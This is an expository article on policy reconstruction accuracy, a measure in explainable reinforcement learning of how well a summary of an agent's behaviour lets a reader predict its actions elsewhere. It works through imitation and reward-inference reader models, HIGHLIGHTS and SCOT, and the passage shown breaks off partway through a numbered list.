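# Policy reconstruction accuracy: testing an explanation of an agent by whether its policy can be rebuilt from it

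## The test and the terms it uses

Policy reconstruction accuracy measures how well a handful of examples of an artificial agent's behavior explain the agent. It is how often someone who has seen only those examples correctly predicts what the agent does in other situations. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning, which is aimed at making trained agents understandable to people, have used tests of this kind since the late 2010s.

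Suppose a buyer is deciding whether to lease a sidewalk delivery robot. The vendor plays six short clips. In one, the robot waits at a crossing until a car has passed. In another, it stops behind a van parked across the sidewalk. In the other four, it travels without incident. The vendor then shows the first frame of a video from a seventh street, which the buyer has never seen, and asks what the robot will do next. The clips explain the robot's behavior well if the buyer predicts correctly for that street and for most of the next twenty, regardless of how clear the buyer found them.

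### The agent and its policy

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. A state is the agent's situation at one moment. For the robot, this is its position, its battery charge and the distance to the nearest pedestrian. An action is a move the agent can make, and a reward is a number it receives after acting, perhaps +10 for a delivered parcel and −100 for a collision. A Markov decision process consists of the set of states, the set of actions, a function that gives the reward for each action in each state, and a function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

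A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in every state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which fix one action per state, from stochastic ones, which give each action a probability. The test is simplest for deterministic policies, because there is only one right answer to what the robot does next. Here, $\pi^*$ denotes the policy the agent actually has, including its mistakes. The star usually marks the optimal policy, the one that earns the most reward, as it does in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022).

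A state-action pair is one situation together with what the agent does in it, and a trajectory is a run of successive pairs, like one of the vendor's clips. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy, usually with later rewards counted for less. Suppose that at a busy crossing the robot's Q-value is 8 for waiting and −60 for going. The choice matters a great deal there, but it hardly matters on an empty sidewalk where the Q-value is 8 for keeping left and 7.9 for keeping right. Some methods choose clips by finding large gaps like the one at the crossing.

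### Where the measure comes from

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, posed the underlying problem of how to show a user what an agent does across carefully selected states before the user has to rely on it. They intended such a summary to help with practical decisions, such as choosing between competing systems or deciding how much autonomy to give one. Most explanation methods of the time justified a single decision after the agent had made it. For a medical agent, such a method would explain why it prescribed one drug to one patient, whereas a summary would show a range of patients and the treatment the agent assigns to each.

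The 2018 paper proposed checking people's understanding by whether they could predict an agent's actions or rank several agents by likely performance. The measure got its name a year later, when the same three authors expanded the proposal in *Summarizing agent strategies* (2019) and listed seven ways to evaluate a summary:

- the computation needed to generate it
- policy reconstruction accuracy
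- whether a reader can tell what rewards the agent pursues
- how well a person works alongside the agent after seeing the summary
- whether people can tell which of several agents will do better, and where an agent has blind spots
- how well people feel they understand the agent
- the mental effort the summary costs them

Policy reconstruction accuracy has two forms on this list. In the computational form, the experimenter assumes a model of how a reader generalizes from examples, runs it on the summary and counts how many of its predictions match the agent's actions. In the user-based form, the experimenter asks people what they expect the agent to do in scenarios they have not seen. Huang and colleagues had already used the second form to test people's predictions of a simulated driver.

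Amir and colleagues also used the measure to choose the examples that go into a summary. They hypothesized that a summary from which a program can rebuild the policy would help people too, because it must contain the information that carries over to unseen states. A program can try thousands of candidate summaries overnight, which human volunteers can't do. But they recognized a weakness in this approach, which is that nobody knows in advance how people will generalize. One buyer might predict what the robot will do on the seventh street by recalling the most similar clip, which is roughly how imitation learning works. Another might infer the robot's goal and predict the action that would achieve it, as in inverse reinforcement learning. The two buyers can therefore make different predictions from the same six clips.

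### The objective

Two of the three authors, working with Isaac Lage and Daphna Lifschitz, turned the second use into a formula. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, treat the choice of examples as a case of machine teaching, where the teacher knows what the student should end up believing and looks for the training examples that will get it there. In slightly tidied notation, the problem is

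$$\max_{T \subseteq \mathcal{D}} \; \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^*\big) \quad \text{subject to } |T| = k.$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the full collection of state-action pairs that demonstrate the agent's policy, which for the robot would be all the vendor's footage. $T$ is the summary, the small part of $\mathcal{D}$ that the reader sees, and $k$ is its size. Without a limit on $k$ the problem is trivial, since the vendor could show everything. $M$ is the model of the reader, an assumption about how someone uses a few examples to predict the agent's action in any state. Applying $M$ to $T$ produces the reconstruction $\hat{\pi}(T, M)$, a policy that gives an action for every state, including those the summary leaves out. $\rho$ measures how similar the reconstruction is to the agent's real policy.

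Solving this exactly is infeasible for any sizeable agent, since there are more than a thousand trillion ways to pick six pairs from 1,000. Lage and colleagues therefore build their summaries greedily, adding at each step the example that helps most.

When the vendor uses the formula to pick clips, $M$ is a guess about how the buyer will generalize from them, called the extraction model. The way the buyer naturally generalizes is called the reconstruction model. The formula doesn't ensure that the two models match, so a summary that is optimal under the extraction model may be a poor one for the actual buyer.

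The most common choice for $\rho$ is the one that gives the measure its name. Let $H$ be a set of held-out states, meaning states that are not in the summary. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of them in which the predicted action is the agent's action:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{s \in H} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi^*(s)\big].$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, so a buyer who is right about 14 streets out of 20 scores 0.7. Lage and colleagues also report the value difference, which is the gap between the total reward the agent's policy earns and the total the reconstruction would earn if it were used instead.

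Studies do not always define the summary size $k$ in the same way, which matters when comparing them. Lage and colleagues count states, so six clips of four moves each make a summary of size 24. Septon and colleagues, in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), count trajectories, so the same six clips have size 6.

### Five choices

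Anyone who wants to run the test has to settle five things, and the score depends on all of them.

- Who or what is the reader? It can be a program with a fixed rule for generalizing, a person or, in recent work on other kinds of explanation, a language model.
- Which state-action pairs go into the summary? The vendor could pick clips at random, pick the most dramatic moments, or pick the ones from which some assumed reader would learn most.
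- Which situations does the reader have to predict? Twenty quiet streets make for an easy test, and the buyer might pass it without having watched anything.
- How does a prediction earn credit? Plain accuracy treats a wrong guess about which side of the sidewalk the robot prefers as no better or worse than a wrong guess about whether it stops for a child.
- If the readers are people, who are they, and what do they know already? A former courier brings a good deal of knowledge about sidewalks that no clip supplied.

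### Neighboring tests

Researchers graded explanations by the predictions they make possible before applying the idea to agents. The general term is simulatability, which means how well someone can work out a system's output for a given input. Doshi-Velez and Kim described the basic experiment, forward simulation, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). A person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The same rule applies to agents. If the robot reliably drives into puddles, a buyer who predicts that it will avoid one is marked wrong.

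Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call the version for agents "next action prediction". They like it because it is easy to verify and works in almost any environment. But they note that the next action can be easy to guess, and that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a person can predict single moves and still miss the larger plan. In their version, the explanation concerns the same state that the person must predict. Policy reconstruction is more demanding because no explanation comes with the seventh street, so the buyer has to apply what they learned from the other six. Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), similarly tested explanations of classifiers only on examples they had not explained. They also measured how well people predicted before seeing any explanation,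 so that they could credit the explanations only with the improvement.

Simulatability is still widely used. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) call an explanation useful insofar as it lets someone predict a model's behavior on held-out inputs. The preregistered study *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses forward simulation accuracy over 20 test trials as its main outcome, though it treats prediction as one of several abilities that make up understanding.

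Two other measures are easy to confuse with reconstruction accuracy. The first is the fidelity of a stand-in policy, a simpler policy trained to copy the agent's and serve as an explanation of it. Fidelity measures how closely the two policies match. The VIPER method, for instance, turns a neural network's policy into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) describes a newer variant that divides the states into regions and fits a simple linear rule in each. Saulières counts 34 works that build stand-ins and 29 that summarize policies. Reconstruction accuracy also compares a second policy with the agent's, but a reader builds that policy using only the explanation and $k$ examples, whereas the makers of a stand-in can query the agent as often as they like while training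 it. A decision tree with ten thousand branches could therefore have nearly perfect fidelity and still leave a person who studies it for an hour unable to predict the agent's actions.

The other is a rating of how clear an explanation feels. Ratings are easy to collect, but Gyevnar and Towers argue that they capture users' opinions, not whether the explanation works. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pursue four different goals in the video game Ms. Pacman, gave 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had. People were right 53.0% of the time with short videos of the agent acting in similar situations and 28.7% with a sentence describing its next action, compared with 25% for guessing. Yet they rated their understanding of the two almost equally, at 3.56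 and 3.50 out of 5. These results are a good reason not to use ratings in place of a test, though the figures don't transfer directly to policy reconstruction, because the task was to name a goal rather than predict an action and each person answered only four questions per type of explanation.

Surveys also classify the human version of the test differently. Qing and colleagues list users' predictions under "subjective assessment", next to confidence ratings, because the data come from people. Gyevnar and Towers classify them as objective because each prediction is either right or wrong.

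### Faithful and plausible

The difference between ratings and tests reflects a distinction that *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew for language-processing models. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. An explanation can be either one without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about those that are convincing but not faithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning.

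An explanation made up of examples can mislead even when every example is accurate. The vendor's six clips are all real footage, but if they all come from dry, sunny mornings, the buyer gets a wrong idea of how the robot behaves.

"Faithful" also has two senses. An explanation can be true to the agent's behavior, so that people who rely on it correctly expect what the agent does, or true to the computation that picks the action. Jacovi and Goldberg mean the second. They point out that tests of fidelity and forward simulation infer the second from the first by assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They state this assumption without endorsing it.

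Recent authors relate faithfulness and simulatability in different ways. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, treat prediction as part of faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model does on related inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) mentions the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness. Poché and colleagues separate the two, defining faithfulness as an internal property of the explanation and simulatability as its usefulness to somebody.

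Two delivery robots could take the same action in every possible state even if one plans each route from a map and the other looks up its next move in a table. The same six clips could be used to explain both robots, and any reader would reconstruct both policies with the same accuracy, although the processes inside the robots have almost nothing in common.

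## Choosing who reconstructs the policy

A summary's accuracy depends on who reconstructs the policy from it. In one of the simulations below, the same 24 examples scored 0.91 when one program reconstructed the policy and 0.24 when another did. Both programs worked correctly, but they generalized in different ways, and the examples suited only one of them.

The two programs come from Lage and colleagues. Like the two buyers of the delivery robot, one imitates and the other infers rewards. Psychologists have found evidence that people do both. According to exemplar theory, people classify a new object by its resemblance to objects they remember, and other studies suggest that people make sense of someone's behavior by inferring the goals behind it. Both programs use features, which are numbers that describe a state, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian.

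### Copying from similar states

The imitation reader is a Gaussian random field. *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003) introduced it to classify large collections of images or texts when only a few are labeled. Reconstructing a policy from a summary is the same problem, with states in place of images or texts and actions in place of labels.

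The method treats every state, shown or unseen, as a point in a network. It joins each pair of states with a link whose strength $v(s, s')$ reflects how similar they are. A common choice is

$$v(s, s') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s') \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features of state $s$, and $\sigma$, the length scale, sets how quickly similarity fades as the features move apart. Two identical states have a link of strength 1, and two very different ones have a link close to 0.

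Suppose the robot has only two actions, brake and go, coded as 1 and 0. States in the summary keep the values the reader saw. For all the others, the reader looks for the values that minimize

$$E(\hat{\pi}) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{s, s'} v(s, s')\,\big(\hat{\pi}(s) - \hat{\pi}(s')\big)^2.$$

This sum grows when two similar states have different values, so minimizing it spreads the known actions to similar states. At the minimum, each unseen state's value is the average of the other states' values, weighted by similarity.

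To solve for all the unseen states at once, let $L$ be the matrix that has each state's total link strength on its diagonal and the negative of each individual link strength elsewhere. Write $U$ for the unseen states and $T$ for the summary. Setting the derivative of $E$ to zero gives $L_{UU}\hat{\pi}_U + L_{UT}\pi_T = 0$, and therefore

$$\hat{\pi}_U = -L_{UU}^{-1} L_{UT}\, \pi_T.$$

Suppose an unseen state, X, has a similarity of 0.8 to a state in which the robot brakes and 0.2 to a state in which it goes. Then $L_{UU} = 1$, $L_{UT} = (-0.8, -0.2)$ and $\pi_T = (1, 0)^\top$. The formula gives X a value of 0.8 for "brake", which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the reader predicts that the robot brakes.

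We can add a second unseen state, Y, with a similarity of 0.6 to X, 0.2 to the "go" example and 0 to the "brake" example. The value of X drops to 0.70, and Y gets 0.52, so the reader predicts braking in both states. A reader that copied the nearest example would predict "go" for Y, because the "go" example is the only one that resembles it. The Gaussian random field predicts braking because Y closely resembles X, which in turn resembles the "brake" example.

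Zhu and colleagues also describe the calculation as a random walk. The walker starts at an unseen state, moves from state to state, with stronger links more likely to be followed, and stops when it reaches a state in the summary. The value of the starting state is the probability that the walk ends at a "brake" example. With more than two actions, Lage and colleagues run the calculation for each action against all the others.

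This reader has no information about goals or where actions lead, so its accuracy depends on whether states with similar features call for similar actions. Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared handwritten digits pixel by pixel. With the 0.5 threshold, their method put most of the ones and twos into the class "1", although the ranking of the images was still useful. Similarly, if a child at the curb changes only one feature out of fifty, a reader of policies may predict "go" on nearly every street.

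### Inferring the rewards first

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent pursues some reward, usually a weighted sum of the features. The reader has the features and must find the weights. It then predicts actions by planning for that reward, so unlike the imitation reader, it needs to know what each action leads to.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses a delivery robot that loses 1 point of reward for every step and 3 for crossing mud. We can simplify the example so that each street has one patch of mud and a reader knows the penalty for a step but not the penalty $m$ for the mud. In the first clip, the direct route takes five steps and crosses the patch, while the way around takes seven. The robot goes around. If it is maximizing its reward, then $-7 \geq -5 - m$, so $m$ is at least 2. In the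 second clip, the way around takes nine steps, and the robot drives through the mud. Under the same assumption, $-5 - m \geq -9$, so $m$ is at most 4.

The clips only narrow the mud cost to a range, but that is enough for many predictions. On a grid, a detour between two fixed points always adds an even number of steps. With any mud cost strictly between 2 and 4, the robot therefore goes around a single patch when the detour adds two steps, and through it when the detour adds four or more. A reader who settles on 2.5 will predict the robot's choice correctly on every street of this kind, even though the true cost is different.

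Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the general version, which goes back to work by Ng and Russell in 2000. It relies on feature expectations, the total amount of each feature that the agent can expect to accumulate if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy:

$$\mu(s,a) = \phi(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s_2)] + \cdots$$

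Here $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ are the states that follow, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later amounts count for less. Without discounting, the feature expectations of the direct route in the first clip are simply five steps and one patch of mud. If the summary shows the agent taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent's policy is optimal, the reward weights $w$ must satisfy

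$$w^\top\big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\big) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every alternative action } b.$$

Each alternative rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. The weights left after every comparison are those that make the behavior in the summary optimal. Brown and Niekum call this set the behavioral equivalence class of the demonstrations.

The set always contains more than one answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal, so no demonstration can rule it out, and multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the best actions unchanged. The reader needs some rule for picking one reward. Lage and colleagues use the one that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed. When actions have certain outcomes, it gives each route $\zeta$ the probability

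$$P(\zeta) \propto \exp\big(w^\top f_\zeta\big),$$

where $f_\zeta$ counts the features along the route. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. The reader adjusts the weights until the feature counts it expects match the counts in the demonstrations. Many distributions over routes would match them. This one has the highest entropy, which means that it favors no route more than the counts require.

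In the mud example, suppose the reader keeps the cost of a step at 1 and considers only the two routes on each street. The robot crosses mud once in the two clips. If mud cost 2, the reader would expect 0.50 crossings on the first street and 0.88 on the second. The total of 1.38 is too high, so the reader raises the cost. At a cost of 3, the expected crossings are 0.27 and 0.73, which add up to 1, and the search ends. This is the true cost, but the reader found it partly by luck, because the rule picks the midpoint between 2 and 4 in this case. With only the first clip, the reader would keep raising the cost forever, because no finite cost brings the expected number of crossings down to zero. Lage and colleagues stop the search after 100 rounds.

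Ziebart and colleagues designed the method for imperfect human behavior and tested it on location records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. For trips that were not in the training data, the method predicted the route from the start and destination. Its routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' routes, compared with 72.4% when the fastest route was used as the prediction.

If the imitation reader's features covered only the adjacent squares, it could learn little from the two mud clips, because the robot has mud ahead of it in both but turns aside in one and drives on in the other. If the length of the detour were also a feature, the imitation reader could tell the two streets apart and copy the right action. How well each method does therefore depends partly on which features the experimenter supplies.

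### The same summaries with both readers

Lage and colleagues compared the readers in three simulated worlds. The first is a 9×9 grid of tiles in five colors, worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100. The agent moves through the grid to collect as much as it can. The second is a small Pac-Man board with one food pellet, walls on three sides of the pellet and a ghost that always moves toward Pac-Man. The agent heads for the food by a route that avoids the ghost. The third simulates HIV treatment. Six biomarkers describe the patient, and at each step the agent gives either of two drugs, both or neither.

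For each world, the researchers chose one summary for the imitation reader and one for the reward-inferring reader, then gave both summaries to both readers. They repeated this from 75 random starts. In the grid and Pac-Man, they scored the predictions on every state outside the summary. For HIV, they used the unseen states from five simulated runs of 200 steps.

The two readers did not always get the same features. In the grid, the reward-inferring reader had the color of each tile and a model of where each move leads. The imitation reader cannot plan, so the researchers also gave it the colors of the neighboring tiles. In Pac-Man, the reward-inferring reader had the distance to the food and indicators for eating the food and for being eaten. The imitation reader had the direction of the food and an indicator of whether each move would hit a wall or the ghost. For HIV, both had the six biomarkers,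 but the reward-inferring reader needs a finite list of states, so the researchers sorted the patients' conditions into 100 clusters for it. Some of the difference between the readers may therefore come from their inputs rather than from how they generalize.

The table gives the accuracies of four individual summaries, which Lage and colleagues later showed to people.

| World | Summary chosen for | Accuracy of imitation reader | Accuracy of reward-inferring reader |
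|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | imitation | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| HIV | reward inference | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Grid | imitation | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Grid | reward inference | 0.24 | 0.91 |

Random guessing scores 0.25 for HIV and 0.20 in the grid, so the grid summary chosen for imitation did not improve the reward-inferring reader's predictions. A mismatch did less harm for HIV, particularly when the imitation reader received the summary chosen for reward inference, where it still scored 0.76. These figures illustrate the effect but do not estimate its usual size, because Lage and colleagues deliberately picked summaries for which matching helped.

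The averages over the 75 starts are better evidence, and they show the same pattern in nearly every comparison. A reader did best with the summary chosen for it, even in worlds where the other reader was more accurate. Lage and colleagues don't explain in detail why a mismatch lowers accuracy, but a plausible reason is the form of the summaries. Those chosen for imitation are made up of separate states, picked to cover as many different situations as possible. Those chosen for reward inference in the table are made up of short trajectories, three moves long for HIV and four in the grid. Successive states tend to resemble each other, so a trajectory gives an imitation reader less variety for the same number of states. Conversely, separate states may leave out the choices needed to identify the reward, such as whether the robot takes a long detour.

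With matched summaries, reward inference was more accurate in the grid, and imitation was more accurate for HIV and Pac-Man. Lage and colleagues attribute this to how well each method can represent the policy. The grid agent maximizes a weighted sum of tile colors, so a reader that finds the weights can reproduce the policy exactly. The imitation reader sees only the neighboring tiles, so it can't detect a valuable tile five moves away. It improved with every increase in summary size tested, from 12 states to 60, but the board has only 81 tiles, so with 60 states it was close to memorizing the policy.

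Pac-Man suits imitation for the opposite reason, since the direction of the food and the collision indicators nearly amount to the agent's rule. For HIV, the reward-inferring reader must reduce a continuous process to 100 clusters and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of six biomarkers, whereas the imitation reader only needs patients with similar biomarkers to get similar treatment. Imitation does better for HIV only on average, though, and for the summaries in the table, reward inference is slightly ahead, at 0.91 to 0.89.

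Matching the summary to the reader worked best, with two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the reward-inferring reader did about as well with the summary chosen for imitation as with the one chosen for reward inference. For HIV, the imitation reader predicted few actions correctly from a summary made of four-step trajectories, but its reconstructed policy earned nearly as much total reward as the agent's. The mismatched summary did not do clearly better than the matched one in either case.

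*Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper, looked for summaries that work with either reader. It used the same three worlds, with 20 random starts and larger summaries for the grid and Pac-Man. It found no such summary in the grid, where a mismatch always led to a poor reconstruction. In the other two worlds, some summaries were more robust to a mismatch than others. The imitation reader reconstructed the Pac-Man policy more accurately from two-step trajectories than from longer ones, and the HIV policy more accurately from two or three steps than from four. This fits the idea that long trajectories are repetitive. For HIV, the length scale used to choose the imitation summary also affected how accurately the reward-inferring reader could reconstruct the policy from it.

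The table can help in choosing a summary when the reader is unknown. Suppose a share $p$ of the readers imitate and the rest infer rewards. For HIV, the expected accuracy of the summary chosen for imitation is $0.89p + 0.44(1-p)$, and that of the other summary is $0.76p + 0.91(1-p)$. The first is higher only if $p$ is above 0.78, and the second never falls below 0.76, so the second summary is the safer choice when $p$ is unknown. In the grid, the threshold is about 0.65, but neither summary is safe. Each leaves one kind of reader at or near the level of guessing, so it is worth finding out how the readers generalize before choosing a summary.

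### Readers of other kinds

Two readers that both infer rewards can still learn different things from the same examples. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, simulated seven such readers watching a car on a three-lane highway. The car's reward weighs its distance from another car against its speed, steering and destination. The exact reader rejects every set of weights under which the observed trajectory is not optimal. The other six compare what the car did with what it would have done under other weights. Three of them reject those weights if the difference exceeds a cutoff, while the other three gradually lower the probability of the weights as the difference grows. Within each group, one reader measures the difference in reward, one measures the physical distance between the two trajectories, and one checks whether the car makes the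 same maneuver, such as merging in front of the other car or behind it.

Huang and colleagues chose a sequence of examples for each of the seven readers and added a random sequence. They measured how much probability a reader gave to the car's true weights. This score differs from reconstruction accuracy but depends on the reader in the same way. Each reader learned most from the sequence chosen for it, as the procedure was designed to ensure. Sequences chosen for the readers that measure physical distance also worked fairly well for the others.

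The exact reader found the true weights from all eight sequences, including the random one, and even a single well-chosen example was enough. It is therefore of little use for comparing summaries, because they all get the top score. A program is only useful as a reader if it can fail on a bad summary, so its inference should be about as limited as that of the people it stands in for. When Huang and colleagues tested people, examples chosen for one of the forgiving readers helped them more than the example chosen for the exact reader. However, the researchers concluded that a model based only on reward inference was "not sufficient".

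Another possibility is a reader that assumes the agent follows a routine. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, argue that much everyday behavior needs no explanation in terms of goals. A pedestrian who waits for the green light and then crosses is following a script, and an observer can predict the next step without knowing where the pedestrian is going. In their method, ROTE, a language model writes many short Python programs that could have produced the observed behavior. ROTE then weighs each program $\lambda$ by how well it fits the observed history $h$:

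$$p(\lambda \mid h) \propto p(h \mid \lambda)\, p(\lambda).$$

A program's predicted action gets probability $1-\epsilon$, and the other actions share the remaining $\epsilon$, so a program is not eliminated by one action it fails to predict. The prediction for the next state combines the predictions of the most probable programs. For the delivery robot, a likely program would be "if a car is moving, wait; otherwise go".

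Jha and colleagues compared ROTE, in a grid world and a household simulator, with a neural network that imitates behavior, a method that infers beliefs and goals, and a language model that predicts actions directly. ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than them. In the grid world, it predicted people's actions as well as other people did.

The comparison also shows the limits of the older approaches. The imitating network trained on 900 trajectories in the grid world, so it is unsuitable for reconstructing a policy from six clips. The Gaussian random field can work with a dozen states, but only if the experimenter first decides which features make two states similar. Inferring goals takes less data but a lot of computation for each prediction. ROTE is promising for small summaries because it needs few observations. However, Jha and colleagues gave it the continuous behavior leading up to the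 action it had to predict, while a summary contains selected, scattered moments.

### A program in place of people

The reasons for using a program are mostly practical. A program is fast, which let Lage and colleagues test two readers in three worlds from 75 starts, with five summary sizes and a range of settings. It also gives the same answers each time it reads the same summary, so if the score changes after the vendor swaps one clip, the new clip caused the change. A Gaussian random field has no prior knowledge of sidewalks, so its predictions depend only on the summary and the features and settings the experimenter supplies. Language models lack this advantage. Poché and colleagues found that models predicted a text classifier's outputs with scores above 0.7 before receiving any examples or explanations.

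Scoring a given summary takes much less computation than finding the best one. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard even for an imitation reader that learns a linear rule, so no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, took the idea of measuring simulatability without people further and did away with the reader. They trained roughly 40,000 simple policies to copy neural networks, including linear rules, decision trees and small networks. To compare the different types fairly, they "unfolded" policies into plain Python, with every operation written out in sequence. A linear policy for driving a car up a hill, for example, becomes three weighted sums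 of position and speed, followed by a comparison to find the largest. They then measured two things:

- the time a computer needs to work out one action, which stands for the effort of following a single decision by hand
- the size of the program in bytes, which stands for the effort of reading the whole policy

Decision trees did better than neural networks on the first measure, in line with earlier user studies. On the second, a network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A single decision follows only one path down a tree, but understanding the whole policy requires reading every branch. Unfolding was essential. Without it, policies of the same type scored almost the same whatever their size, which contradicts user studies.

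These measures take little enough computation to apply to thousands of policies, and Kohler and colleagues point out that studies with people take time, need a varied group of participants and raise ethical questions. But the measures estimate how hard it is to apply a policy that one has in full, whereas policy reconstruction tests what a reader can work out from a summary that contains only a few of the policy's results. Two summaries of the same robot would get identical scores, because the policy's size and running time do not depend on which clips the vendor shows. The support from user studies is also indirect, since Kohler and colleagues compared their results with the conclusions of earlier studies and did not test people on the policies in their own study.

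A program's score applies to people only to the extent that they generalize the way the program does. Programs also have advantages that a buyer lacks. The experimenter gives them the relevant features, and the program that infers rewards also has an accurate model of what every action leads to and can plan without mistakes. In Lage and colleagues' later study, people scored lower than the matched programs and sometimes relied on features that the programs did not have, such as the shape of a bar chart.

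Even someone who does infer rewards may not do it the way the standard algorithm does. Lee and colleagues point out that the algorithm generates alternatives by changing one of the robot's actions and then letting the robot follow its usual policy. Some of the resulting routes first avoid the mud and later go through it, which no reward weights in their example would produce. A person watching the clip is more likely to imagine a complete alternative, such as a robot that is heavily penalized for mud and avoids it all the way. Lee and colleagues therefore keep track of what the person believes about the rewards and generate the alternatives from those beliefs. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) also starts from the person's current beliefs. A program that ignores these beliefs can overrate a clip that rules out only routes nobody had in mind,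 and underrate one in which the robot does the opposite of what a person expected.

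## Choosing which state-action pairs to show

The vendor may have hours of footage, but the buyer will watch only six clips. Some methods choose clips by looking only at the agent and picking the moments when its decisions have the largest consequences. Others use a model of the reader to search for the examples that would teach that reader the most, so the quality of the summary depends on how accurate the model is.

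### The most important moments

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score a state by how much depends on the agent's decision there. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

The robot's decision has an importance of 68 at the busy crossing and 0.1 on the empty sidewalk. *I Don't Think So* (2021) gives another example of an important state, a car reaching its highway exit, where driving on would mean a long detour. The algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, goes through recordings of the agent and keeps the states with the highest importance.

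The highest-scoring states may all come from the same crossing, so a variant of the algorithm adds a state only if it differs enough from those already in the summary. Amir and Amir found that people judged agents' capabilities more accurately from HIGHLIGHTS summaries than from baseline summaries, and that the variant improved accuracy further.

A related method looks for critical states, which it identifies by how decided the policy is. The usual measure is the entropy of the action probabilities:

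$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s) \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

If the robot waits 99% of the time at a crossing and goes 1% of the time, the entropy is about 0.06. If it is equally likely to keep left or right on an empty sidewalk, the entropy is 0.69. The method suits agents whose training rewards them for varying their actions, because such an agent settles on one action mainly where the others would earn it less reward. It can't rank the states of a deterministic policy, because they all have zero entropy.

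Both methods are quick and need no assumptions about the reader. But neither checks whether the chosen examples help anyone predict the agent's other actions, and sometimes they don't. In the two mud clips from the previous section, the robot's route was better than the alternative by only one point of reward, so both clips have an importance of 1 and would rank below any busy crossing. Yet together they are enough to predict what the robot does on every street with one patch of mud, whereas most buyers would have expected the robot to wait for traffic without seeing a clip.

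Choosing pairs by importance suits some purposes better than others. Amir and colleagues argue that a summary should be relevant to the user's goal. They also suggest telling users how likely each state is. Otherwise, someone who sees six narrow escapes may conclude that the robot has one on every trip.

### Examples that teach a program

If the vendor knows how the reader generalizes, it can use the reader's predictions to choose which pairs to show. For the imitation reader, which copies what the agent did in similar states, Lage and colleagues adapted a method from active learning, where a program decides which examples would be most useful to have labeled. Such a program has to estimate how much each label would reduce its errors, but the vendor can count the reader's errors because it already knows what the robot does in every state.

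The procedure tries adding each remaining pair to the summary, recomputes the reader's predictions and keeps the pair that leaves the fewest errors:

$$(s,a)_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{(s,a) \in U} \; \sum_{(s',a') \in U \setminus (s,a)} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{\pi}^{+}(s') \neq a'\big].$$

$U$ contains the pairs outside the summary, and $\hat{\pi}^{+}$ is the reconstruction after the trial addition. (The published formula has an equals sign in the brackets, which would count correct predictions, but the text describes minimizing errors.) Choosing six pairs from 1,000 this way takes about 6,000 trials, far fewer than an exhaustive search, but a greedy search can miss two examples that help only together.

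For the reader that infers rewards, Lage and colleagues used SCOT, short for Set Cover Optimal Teaching, which Brown and Niekum developed. Each action in a summary puts constraints on the reward weights, and SCOT looks for the fewest trajectories that together impose all the constraints the full policy would. It works as follows:

1. List the constraints implied by the agent's actions in all states.
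2. Remove those that follow from the others.
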